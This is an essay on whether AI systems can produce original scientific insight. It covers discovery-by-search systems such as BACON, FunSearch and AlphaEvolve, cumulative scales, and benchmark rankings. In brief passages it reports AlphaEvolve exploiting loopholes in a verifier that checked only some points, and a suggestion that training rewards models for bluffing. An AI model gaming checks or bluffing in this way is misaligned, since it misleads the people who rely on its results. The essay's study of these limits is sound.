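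Wolf argues from his own education. He had always got top marks because he could tell where a teacher was heading and what an examiner would ask. As a doctoral student, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could rarely invent anything that was not in a book, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He concludes that Einstein was not a scaled-up good student. Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything in what Wolf calls his "training dataset". A model can do well on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam by reaching answers that somebody already has. Wolf thinks that language models mostly fill in gaps between things people know. He repeated his doubts to Nolan (2025) in June 2025, in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*.

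The anecdote is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wolf was comparing himself with other doctoral students, nearly all of whom had presumably also done very well in examinations. Within such a group, examination skill can explain little of the difference between good and mediocre researchers, even if almost nobody could do the research without it.

King is more specific about the missing ability. He writes that a scientist can discover only what its language can represent, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of how a machine could invent concepts its designers never specified. Logicians call part of this problem predicate invention. Suppose a program knows only the relation "parent" and has to describe everyone from whom a person descends. It can list parents, parents of parents, and so on without end. If it invents "ancestor", two rules are enough: a parent is an ancestor, and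 so is any parent of an ancestor. King only partly agrees with Wolf, however. He thinks the central problem for AI scientists is integrating abilities that already exist separately, and he expects language models to help invent concepts.

### The argument from training

These writers share an argument that none of them sets out in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train models to predict existing text, or reward them for answers that somebody can check.
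2. A new framework often scores worse at first by existing standards.
3. Choosing a good question has no agreed reward.
4. Therefore better performance on the lower tiers need not produce the top one.

King supports the first premise, arguing that training a system to predict scientific papers rewards it for conforming to what scientists have written, so even a model that reproduced the literature perfectly might never start a scientific revolution. Asimov Press gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London and found that they were highest on low ground, where he supposed that foul air collected. The actual cause was contaminated water, and low-lying districts were closer to the polluted Thames. A model trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths well, but it could not have found the cause because the records were organized around air.

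The usual reply is that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results, does not depend on imitating people. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that treated the search for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as a game. It found faster methods than some of the best that people had designed. The Go program AlphaGo had earlier astonished professional players with its "move 37".

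Wolf answers that move 37 was still a straight-A student's response to a question defined by the rules of Go. He thinks the equivalent of Einstein's insight would be inventing Go. This answer works, but it gives up part of the premise, since machines can go far beyond human examples even if they haven't clearly gone beyond the goal that people set.

OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture showed more clearly how much AI models can achieve within such a goal. The conjecture says that the greatest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among n points, grows only barely faster than n: for any fixed δ > 0, it stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. King reports that it used an unexpected link between geometry and algebraic number theory, and that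 the mathematician Timothy Gowers judged the result good enough for the strongest journals.

Wolf had written that language models had generated no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. That claim is now hard to maintain. He set a higher bar for an Einstein-level advance in mathematics, which would have to both connect unrelated fields and propose a fruitful new area of research. The model made a connection, but whether it leads to a new area depends on what mathematicians do with it.

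### Is a new concept a recombination?

A deeper reply is that people, too, only recombine. Darwin borrowed from Charles Lyell's geology and from Thomas Malthus's account of competition for resources. Wolf cites Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who proposed using CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, to edit genes. Their proposal looks combinational on Boden's scheme, although Wolf offers it as a change of paradigm. King also accepts that recombination can be creative.

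Special relativity fits less neatly. Einstein started from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and so is the speed of light. Neither was entirely new, since the first went back in part to Galileo and the second had roots in Maxwell's theory. They seem to contradict each other unless one gives up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Einstein's radical step was to give up that assumption, which nearly everybody took for granted.

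A program can drop assumptions too. If a theory has 20 assumptions, they have 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, which a computer could list in a moment. Nearly all would be useless, so the ability to recognize which change is worth keeping may be scarcer than the ability to produce changes.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* proposes two conditions for recognizing a useful concept. First, the concept must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its definition. A 50-symbol definition that saves 8 symbols in each solution meets this condition if the family has at least seven problems. Second, the concept must make some problems solvable that previously required too much search. For example, if a solution needs 12 steps and each step is one of 10 basic operations, there are a trillion candidates to search. If adding an eleventh operation cuts the solution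 to 4 steps, there are only 14,641.

A program called DreamCoder already does something like inventing concepts. It solves small programming tasks, turns recurring fragments into new operations, and uses those to solve harder tasks. It works only in formal languages, on a fixed range of tasks and with an evaluator that people supply. Even so, it is a counterexample to the claim that no machine can invent a concept, and it suggests that the difficulty lies in doing so across an open field such as biology. King describes a related approach, in which a language model proposes concepts and a logic program rejects those that are inconsistent or explain too little.

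### Judging a new framework

The second premise is partly true. When an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide it. Einstein discarded the ether. According to Asimov Press, their theories initially explained the known data about equally well. Darwin's theory lacked a mechanism for heredity, and the one he later added was wrong. Copernicus's theory more clearly scored worse. If the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, but astronomers could not detect any shift until the 1830s.

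"Often scores no better" would therefore be more accurate than "often scores worse", and it is enough to support the argument. A reward for fitting the data gives a system no reason to move from Lorentz's theory to Einstein's. But developers can also reward other qualities, such as simplicity, which would have favoured Einstein's theory because it did not need the ether. Rewarding simplicity would have helped less with Copernicus, whose system still needed many small circular motions to match the planets' movements.

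*Beyond Fixed Representations* identifies a harder problem, which it calls the verifier gap. Some of a concept's value lies in problems that nobody can state until the concept exists. No evaluator in 1850 could have credited Maxwell's theory with making radio possible. People face this difficulty too, and they deal with it imperfectly by letting many researchers pursue ideas that look unpromising and seeing years later which ones proved fruitful. A large population of AI agents could in principle do the same, if someone were willing to fund the failures.

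### Choosing the question

Moradifam thinks that choosing the question is the part of mathematics that remains human. AI may suggest promising problems, he writes, but what counts as deep or interesting depends on mathematicians' taste and shared culture. Franceschelli and Musolesi write that the most creative outputs of language models so far have depended heavily on careful prompting, so some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

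If developers rewarded questions by how much information the answers would provide, a trivial question could score as high as an important one. Suppose a system considers yes and no equally likely answers to two questions, whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is even and whether a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Each answer would provide exactly one bit of information, but only the answer about ulcers would change medicine.

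King suggests better signs of a good question. It should bear on other beliefs or have practical uses, and sensible places to look for one are where papers contradict each other or where current theories predict measurements badly. A system that scored questions on such signs could rank questions about ulcers above questions about pi. King adds that importance is partly social, because people have to decide which needs come first. The third premise is therefore right that there is no agreed reward, but there are partial ones, and human scientists have little more to guide them.

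### How much follows

The premises support the conclusion that better performance at lower tiers *need not* lead to the top tier, because nothing in the training is designed to produce new frameworks. Many people who make the argument seem to want the stronger conclusion that it *will not*, which the premises can't support. Training often produces abilities that nobody rewarded directly, just as natural selection produced brains capable of theoretical physics without ever favouring anyone for skill in it.

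The evidence from current systems is mixed. *Beyond Fixed Representations* cites studies which found that language models' research ideas, unlike human ones, fall within a narrow range and mostly recombine existing work. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture shows that such a range can still include a result that specialists had missed for decades. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) leaves open whether AI can leap to a new framework, and warns that incremental results could multiply while paradigm shifts become rarer.

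That pattern would be likely for some years even if insight were only more of the same ability. People can take decades to recognize the value of a new framework, as they did with Riemann's, and capable language models have existed for far less time. The lack of any recognized framework from a machine is therefore only weak evidence that machines cannot produce one.

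## Discovery as search plus checking

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that discovery is the result of a search and needs no special ability. Someone proposes candidate answers, tests them, drops the failures and modifies the promising ones. Onlookers call the result insight because they see only the candidate that worked. Discovery is rare because there are vastly more possible ideas than anyone can try, and testing one may take years. A machine that proposes good candidates and tests them quickly should therefore make discoveries.

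Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) argue for this view in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*. They divide science into smaller jobs, such as designing experiments, finding regularities in data and deriving predictions, and claim that each job is ordinary problem-solving. An expert in a well-understood field has strong methods, tailored to that field, and can often recognize a problem and calculate the answer. Nobody has such methods in a new field, so even a great scientist must use weak methods, which work anywhere because they assume little. One weak method is generate-and-test, and another is heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to modify earlier candidates into new ones.

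On this account, Kuhn's normal science resembles expert problem-solving, while his revolutionary science resembles a novice's trial and error. If Simon and colleagues are right, a scientific revolution takes more searching than normal science but no higher mental faculty. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) treats intuition as a search heuristic that leads mathematicians quickly to promising regions but sometimes makes them miss a pattern elsewhere.

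### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon's group tested the idea with BACON, a series of programs that look for laws in data. Langley and Zytkow (1988) explain how it works in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*. People give BACON a list of quantities and their measured values. To relate two quantities, it applies three rules:

- If one rises as the other rises, define their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, define their product.
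- If a quantity stays constant, state that as a law.

BACON then applies the same rules to each quantity it has defined.

Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table uses planetary data like the data in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019), with D in multiples of the earth's distance and P in years. The last three columns are calculated from unrounded values.

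| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.863 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON defines D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. The new quantity rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets D³/P². That stays within about 0.1% of 1 for all three planets, and BACON outputs it as a law. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes an early version of the program that also found the ideal gas law with a few simple rules of this kind.

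People can find Kepler's law in much the same way. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), 14 people received equivalent data with no hint that the numbers concerned planets. Four of them found the law and a fifth came very close, so getting from the numbers to the formula evidently does not require Kepler's talent.

### Searching for something new

BACON rediscovered laws that its designers already knew, but similar methods have also produced new knowledge. When Don Swanson linked fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, the facts he needed about the circulation were already in the literature. The link was hard to find because there were so many possible ones, since 10,000 medical topics make about 50 million pairs. King points out that such a hypothesis can remain hidden because nobody can read all the relevant papers. Checking it takes separate work, because only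 a trial with patients can show whether fish oil helps.

King's robot Adam did its own checking. It stored background knowledge about yeast and a set of competing hypotheses as statements in logic. It then chose an experiment that would help distinguish between the hypotheses, ran it with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Choosing experiments well saves a lot of work. Suppose exactly one of eight equally likely hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time could take seven experiments, while experiments that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses would take three.

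King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through such cycles. He is describing his own project, but the claim is modest, because biologists set the question Adam worked on, the functions of yeast genes, and supplied the logical language it used.

### Propose, score, revise

In most recent systems a language model replaces the handwritten rules for proposing candidates. The basic loop has four steps:

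1. A person writes a verifier that scores any candidate, and supplies a simple candidate to start from.
2. The generator, usually a language model, receives some of the best candidates so far and proposes variations.
3. The verifier scores the variations and rejects any that break the rules.
4. The system stores the rest, and mostly picks high scorers for the next round.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this loop on an open problem about cap sets, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line, where lines wrap around so that 0 follows 2. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four of the nine possible points, but nobody knows how large a cap set can be in eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points.

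FunSearch searched for a short program that gave every point a priority, rather than searching through sets of points directly. A fixed routine then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the size of the resulting set was the program's score. To get each new program, FunSearch gave the language model two earlier ones, the worse one first, and prompted it to write the next in the series. It kept several separate populations of programs so that one mediocre idea could not take over the whole search. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the populations and restarted each with a good program from a surviving one.

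The search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, and the experiments used around a million samples from the language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model made little use of the mathematical context and served mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Their results did not depend much on which language model they used. This is good evidence for Simon's view, because a generator without much understanding made a discovery once it had a reliable verifier and enough attempts.

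In a related result, however, people supplied an important idea. A constant whose exact value is unknown measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. FunSearch raised the lower bound on this constant from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, and told FunSearch to search only for symmetric solutions. That raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the total gain came after people had spotted the symmetry. The best upper bound is still far higher, at 2.756.

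AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, edits programs of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Unlike FunSearch, it benefits from better language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It usually evolved search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to a language model could then lead to millions of quick checks.

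In one case, three Google DeepMind systems worked on a version of the Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction, in a geometry with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a construction, Gemini Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Developers have since put the method to practical use. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to software that computes on encrypted data. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The gains seem to come largely from the method, since a system built outside Google can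 reproduce many of them.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach, but that nobody had found because trying the right combination of standard ideas took too long. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. They suggest mathematicians could label a problem "AlphaEvolve-hard" if the system fails to solve it. On the search view, this would be a natural way to grade discoveries by how much searching and checking they take. The label would need a date and a computing budget, because the next version may solve a problem that the current one can't.

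### When the verifier can be wrong

Romera-Paredes and colleagues said that proving theorems was outside FunSearch's scope because nobody knew how to give an unfinished proof a useful score. Aletheia's loop of generator, verifier and reviser avoids the need for such a score by having a language model check the whole proof. Feng and colleagues separated the verifier from the generator because they found that a model could recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that the model may overlook these flaws because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a false conclusion look well supported.

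The separation helped. Aletheia did better on olympiad-style problems than Deep Think with the same base model, at every compute level tested. It also often reports that it has failed, which saves time for the people working with it. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned answers to fewer than 60% of the problems, and just over 82% of those answers were correct.

An error rate of nearly 18% shows how much the search view depends on the verifier. A program that checks cap sets never approves a bad one, so more attempts can only help. With a fallible verifier, more attempts also give errors more chances to get through. If a verifier wrongly passes 1% of bad proofs, the chance that at least one of 100 independent bad proofs passes is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

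### Why a concept can be worth more than a faster computer

Even a perfect verifier leaves the problem of the size of the search. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a rough estimate of the time T needed to find a proof:

T ≈ b^(αm)

Here m is the length of the shortest proof, b is the effective number of choices at each step, and α is a constant of about 1. Good heuristics discard most choices immediately and bring b close to 1, but the time still grows exponentially. Rearranging the formula gives the greatest length a system can reach in time T:

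m ≈ log T / (α log b)

A thousandfold increase in computing adds log 1000 / (α log b) steps to this length. With α = 1, that is 3 steps if b is 10, about 10 if b is 2, and about 72 if b is 1.1. A system with a smaller b gains more steps, but it could already find longer proofs, so the proportional gain doesn't depend on b or α. If a system can already try 10¹² candidates, the increase raises log T from 12 to 15, and the reachable length grows by a quarter.

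A new concept can reduce the search far more because it shortens the proof. With b = 1.1, a definition that cuts a 400-step proof to 200 steps reduces the search from about 4 × 10¹⁶ attempts to 2 × 10⁸. Even if the extra option at each step raises b to 1.12, about 7 × 10⁹ attempts are enough.

Mathematicians depend on such savings all the time. The longest proof in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, had about 600 lines in October 2025. Barkeshli and colleagues report that it would expand to 10¹⁰⁴ lines if someone wrote it out using only the most basic terms. No conceivable computer could print that proof, let alone find it by searching among basic steps.

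This seems to favour people who regard concept formation as a separate ability. Proponents of the search view can reply that a system can search for concepts too, as DreamCoder does when it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions. Barkeshli and colleagues speculate that finding a concept of size c in a library of size N takes about N × b^c time. Large concepts would take too long to find directly, but small ones can build on one another. If each definition uses the one below it ten times, ten layers represent 10¹⁰ basic steps, even though each definition is short. A long series of short searches could therefore lead to a deep concept, provided that the system keeps the right definitions along the way.

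### Who set up the search?

The main objection is that people do the hardest part before the search begins, by supplying the variables, the scoring rule and the problem. For Kepler's law, once somebody has decided to compare a planet's distance from the sun (D) with its orbital period (P), a program could try all nine formulas Dᵃ/Pᵇ with a and b from 1 to 3. But astronomers observe angles in the sky, and they needed Copernicus's idea that the planets go round the sun before they could work out the distances. BACON was given those distances as data.

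Writing a scoring rule also takes judgement. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes. For example, if a verifier only checked certain points to see whether a function was positive, the system could find a function that passed but was negative between those points. The team took up to a few hours on average to prepare a problem, but most of their problems already asked for the largest or smallest value of something. The users in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that led it to valid solutions.

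A small hint can greatly improve a search. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and at first it stayed well short of the best known result. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately did much better and eventually matched the known result to within a small error. Nobody can confidently give such a hint for an open problem.

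Simon and colleagues recognized this difficulty, asking what Darwin was looking for, beyond a way to order confusing data, and how a chemist before Antoine Lavoisier would have defined "the problem of combustion". They answer that people solve complex problems by dividing them into simpler ones. That is true, but someone still has to find a useful division, and in these examples finding it was much of the achievement.

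A better reply is that some systems supply part of the set-up themselves. BACON could do this in a small way. When two blocks joined by a stretched spring are released, the ratio of their accelerations is the same however far the spring was stretched. Each pair of blocks has its own ratio, but BACON could give each block a single number, so that the ratio for any pair can be calculated from their two numbers. Ten blocks then need 10 numbers instead of a table of 100 ratios. These numbers are the blocks' masses, although mass was not among the inputs.

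Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, had no set problem to solve. It started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and made new ones by specializing, generalizing and combining them. It used rules of thumb to identify which results looked interesting. AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers. It also found the statement that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. Its successor, EURISKO, searched for new rules of thumb as well as new concepts.

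AM shows that a program can form concepts and conjectures that nobody asked for, but people had written its starting concepts and its rules about what is interesting. Lenat later attributed part of AM's success to the programming language he chose, Lisp, in which a small change to a mathematical definition often produces another meaningful definition. The choice of Lisp made AM's search easier, much as the choice of variables made BACON's search easier.

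Newer systems need less of this help. Barkeshli and colleagues describe Minimo, which trains a language model only on its own growing stock of mathematics. It proposes conjectures, tries to prove them and learns from the results. Another system, Fermat, makes new statements from theorems it has already proved, for example by fixing a variable at a particular value. So far, the two have found theorems only in arithmetic and other elementary topics. Barkeshli and colleagues' "acid test" is whether a system keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs, and they knew of no system that had passed it.

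The hard part is finding truths that are interesting, since new ones are easy to produce. For example, joining ten true statements in pairs with "and", then repeating the process twice on the results, gives roughly 10⁸ true statements, none of them worth reading.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest scoring a theorem by the length of its shortest proof divided by the length of its statement. Fermat's Last Theorem scores high because its statement fits on one line and the known proof is enormous. But a statement about whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is even would also score high, if the only way to prove it is a huge calculation. Another measure they discuss is how much a theorem shortens the proofs of other theorems. This would correctly rank the statement about pi at the bottom, but it would also rank the first theorem of a new field there until somebody used it to prove others.

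The reply therefore refutes the claim that machines cannot form their own concepts or questions, since they have done both for decades. It is much weaker on the scoring rule, because people still decide what these systems should count as interesting, and no rule they have written so far has kept a system productive for long.

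## Do AI systems reach the tiers in order?

The computer that disproved Euler's conjecture in 1966 could not have passed a school examination. People who grade AI systems can treat such cases as exceptions and keep a single ordered scale if they are rare, but if they are common, a high grade gives little assurance that a system can do the tasks in lower tiers.

The five views lead to different predictions. On a single scale, a system that passes a high tier also passes every lower one, so people can safely give routine work to any system that can solve open problems. Supporters of ability profiles expect frequent exceptions, because an easy task may require much more of some ability than a hard task does. Under the search view, exceptions should occur where a program can check answers quickly, since a system may solve open problems there without much other knowledge. If original insight is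 a different kind of ability, systems could pass the lower tiers in order and then stay below the top one for a long time. People who want separate scales expect any order to hold only on the performance scale, so they would compare systems that receive the same amount of human help.

### Cumulative scales

The sociologist Louis Guttman defined this kind of order precisely in the 1940s. On a cumulative scale, often called a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes all the easier ones. School arithmetic comes close, because a pupil who can do long division can nearly always multiply and add. If the items form a perfect scale, the total score shows which ones a person passed. A pupil who passes two of these three items must have passed addition and multiplication and failed long division.

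Five tiers allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of passes and failures. Only six of them fit a cumulative scale, in which a system that passes one tier also passes every tier below it. In this invented example, four of the five systems fit.

| System | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
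| D | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| E | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

System D solves open problems but fails at routine tasks. Changing one of its results, the failure at tier 1, would make it fit, so the table contains one error in 25 results. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the number of errors divided by the total number of results:

1 − 1/25 = 0.96

Researchers usually want a coefficient of at least 0.90. A stricter count compares each system's results with the pattern its number of passes predicts. System D has three passes, so the scale predicts that it passes only tiers 1 to 3. But it fails tier 1 and passes tier 4, which adds two errors and lowers the coefficient to 0.92.

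Both figures overstate how well the scale fits the results. Someone who ignored the scale and guessed the most common result in each column would get 19 of the 25 right, because nearly every system passes tier 1 and none passes tier 5. The scale's one error should therefore be compared with those six wrong guesses rather than with all 25 results, which gives 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83 (0.67 on the stricter count).

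The answer also depends on the pass marks. Suppose a system gets 94% of routine tasks right and solves 60% of hard problems. With a pass mark of 80% at both tiers, it passes the lower tier and fails the higher, which is consistent with the expected order. If the pass marks are 95% for routine tasks and 50% for hard problems, the same system is an exception because it fails the lower tier and passes the higher.

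A system can follow the order well and still sometimes fail a routine task. Suppose it does 98% of routine tasks and solves 30% of open problems. If somebody picks one task of each kind at random, there is a 0.6% chance (0.02 × 0.30) that the system fails the routine one and solves the open one. Users try millions of tasks, so they are bound to find such pairs and share the funniest. An anecdote about a brilliant model that miscounted the letters in a word is therefore weak evidence against the order, unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

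### What the well-known tests cover

Between them, five well-known tests cover much of the range from routine work to hard problems.

| Test | What a system has to do | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out ordinary work on a computer | Routine task |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists | Expert recall |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from many academic fields | Expert recall |
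| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 4 | Solve mathematics problems with known answers, from advanced student level up to research level | Hard problem with a known answer |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game | Unclear |

A system's percentage scores on these tests are not directly comparable, so lining them up does not reliably show whether it reaches the tiers in order. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so a system that knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 60%. Guessing does not help on a FrontierMath problem whose answer is a large number. Partial credit causes a similar problem on computer tasks. An agent that completes nine out of ten steps in every job may earn 90% on a test that counts steps and 0% on one that counts finished jobs.

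Test makers also choose questions that current systems fail, whatever the tier. A low score on a new test of office work and a high score on an old test of chemistry may reflect little more than the ages of the tests. Once the best systems score close to the maximum on a test, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them.

An average also hides whether a system solves the easier questions in a test before the harder ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Zhou and colleagues point out that this average gives no informed estimate for any single question, even one known to be very easy or very hard. On a perfect cumulative scale, the total score would be enough to identify the tasks solved, so a system that solved 20 of 40 would have solved the 20 easiest. Without that scale, it might have solved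 any of about 138 billion sets of 20.

This is a practical problem for people who estimate the risk of AI-assisted hacking. *Cybench* is a set of exercises from hacking competitions, whose difficulty is usually measured by how long the first human team took to solve each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that a model which solves a 40-minute exercise may still fail some shorter ones. But published results often give only an overall score, so the researchers still had to adopt some order of difficulty to work out what a model could probably do.

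### One number for each model

There is some good evidence that a single scale can cover many models and tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark, assuming that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two numbers. The resulting ranking of models broadly matches users' experience. For example, it places GPT-5 above o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

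A method that fits all scores to one scale always produces a single order, even if abilities don't follow one. Suppose model X scores 90% on mathematics and 50% on computer work, and model Y scores the reverse. If the two tests are equally difficult overall, both models get the same capability number, and the fit predicts roughly 70% in all four cases. Each prediction is off by about 20 points, and nobody could see this from the ranking alone. The top of the scale is also uncertain. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

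*GIM* (2026), a test whose questions each draw on several kinds of thinking, looks for such differences directly by estimating each model's ability separately for each kind of question. Most estimates were within a few tenths of a logit of the model's overall ability. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and an increase of 0.3 logits raises a 50% chance of success to about 57%. The ranking of the models also stayed the same for most kinds of question. Exceptions included Meta's Muse Spark on spatial questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about time.

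Supporters of a single scale can fairly cite this result, but *GIM* offers a less favourable explanation, which is that a typical question in the test requires several kinds of reasoning at once. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in many other benchmarks, so the scores for different abilities were never very distinct. Testing whether a system can have one ability without another requires tasks that isolate each ability.

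Rankings from late 2026 differ on which model is best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and moved ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Arena ranks models by having people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In its general ranking for the last full week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 came eighth with 1,502, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports. But in Arena's web design ranking, Fable 5.2 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth.

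These gaps are small. Under the Elo formula, a 25-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 54% of the time, and IT之家 stresses that Arena measures preference rather than ability. Still, three rankings order two leading models differently, so which one is more capable depends on the work. A single scale is better at separating models released years apart.

### An open problem and a puzzle game

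OpenAI reported an exception in July 2026, when it said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. This decades-old conjecture holds that any network that stays connected if any one link is removed has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The same model scored low on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of two-dimensional puzzle games that people can solve. On one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

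This result looks like System D from the invented table, but it is less clear where the games belong on a scale from routine tasks to original insight. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a challenge to adapt to new interactive environments, and the player receives no rules or goal. Such a task has no known procedure, so it isn't routine, even if a child could do it. The result therefore contradicts a scale that ranks tasks by how hard people find them, but not necessarily one that ranks them by how much new thinking they need.

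Much of the exception also came from the test set-up. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two features. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. The score tripled, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game that had stopped every model at level one. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but its explanation is plausible, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

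ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, publishes results for more than one harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. If the pass mark were 80%, Astra would pass only with the second harness.

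According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% by December with a harness of the second kind. The gap that looked deep in July had nearly disappeared for systems with a suitable memory. Anyone using GPT-5.6 Sol without the two settings did encounter the gap, but it is poor evidence of a lasting difference between mathematical ability and the ability to learn a new game.

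The same competition produced better evidence for the profile view. One competitor, entering as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, where the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. The winning programs run offline and were designed for these puzzles. Such a program may score near the top of one test and be unable to hold a conversation. Like chess programs, these specialized systems don't fit a cumulative scale, so the question of order makes sense only for systems intended for general use.

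### Research tasks in four stages

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the tiers. Wang, Lv and colleagues wrote 82 tasks based on the daily work of a research intern in AI and sorted them into four stages.

| Stage | Share of tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 32% | Follow an established workflow under guidance |
| Integration | 28% | Combine several tools and steps |
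| Innovation | 27% | Contribute ideas of its own with little guidance |
| Open-ended | 13% | Define and solve an ambiguous problem that needs deep insight |

If agents reached the tiers in order, success should fall from adaptation to open-ended work. However, Wang and colleagues break down their scores by a different classification, the type of situation, so their published tables do not settle the matter. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent, completed 68.3% of the tasks:

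- 76.9% of "mindset" tasks, such as refusing an order to falsify data
- 76.2% of "interaction" tasks, such as finding out which colleague has a password
- 64.7% of "context" tasks, such as judging whether a paper's results are credible
- 57.1% of "hands-on" tasks, such as finding the fault in a failed experiment

The agent did worst at hands-on technical work, which many people would expect to be its strength. This could be chance, because there were only 14 hands-on tasks and the agent attempted each one once. Qwen-3.6-Plus, a weaker model overall, beat Opus 4.7 on hands-on work by one task in the same harness.

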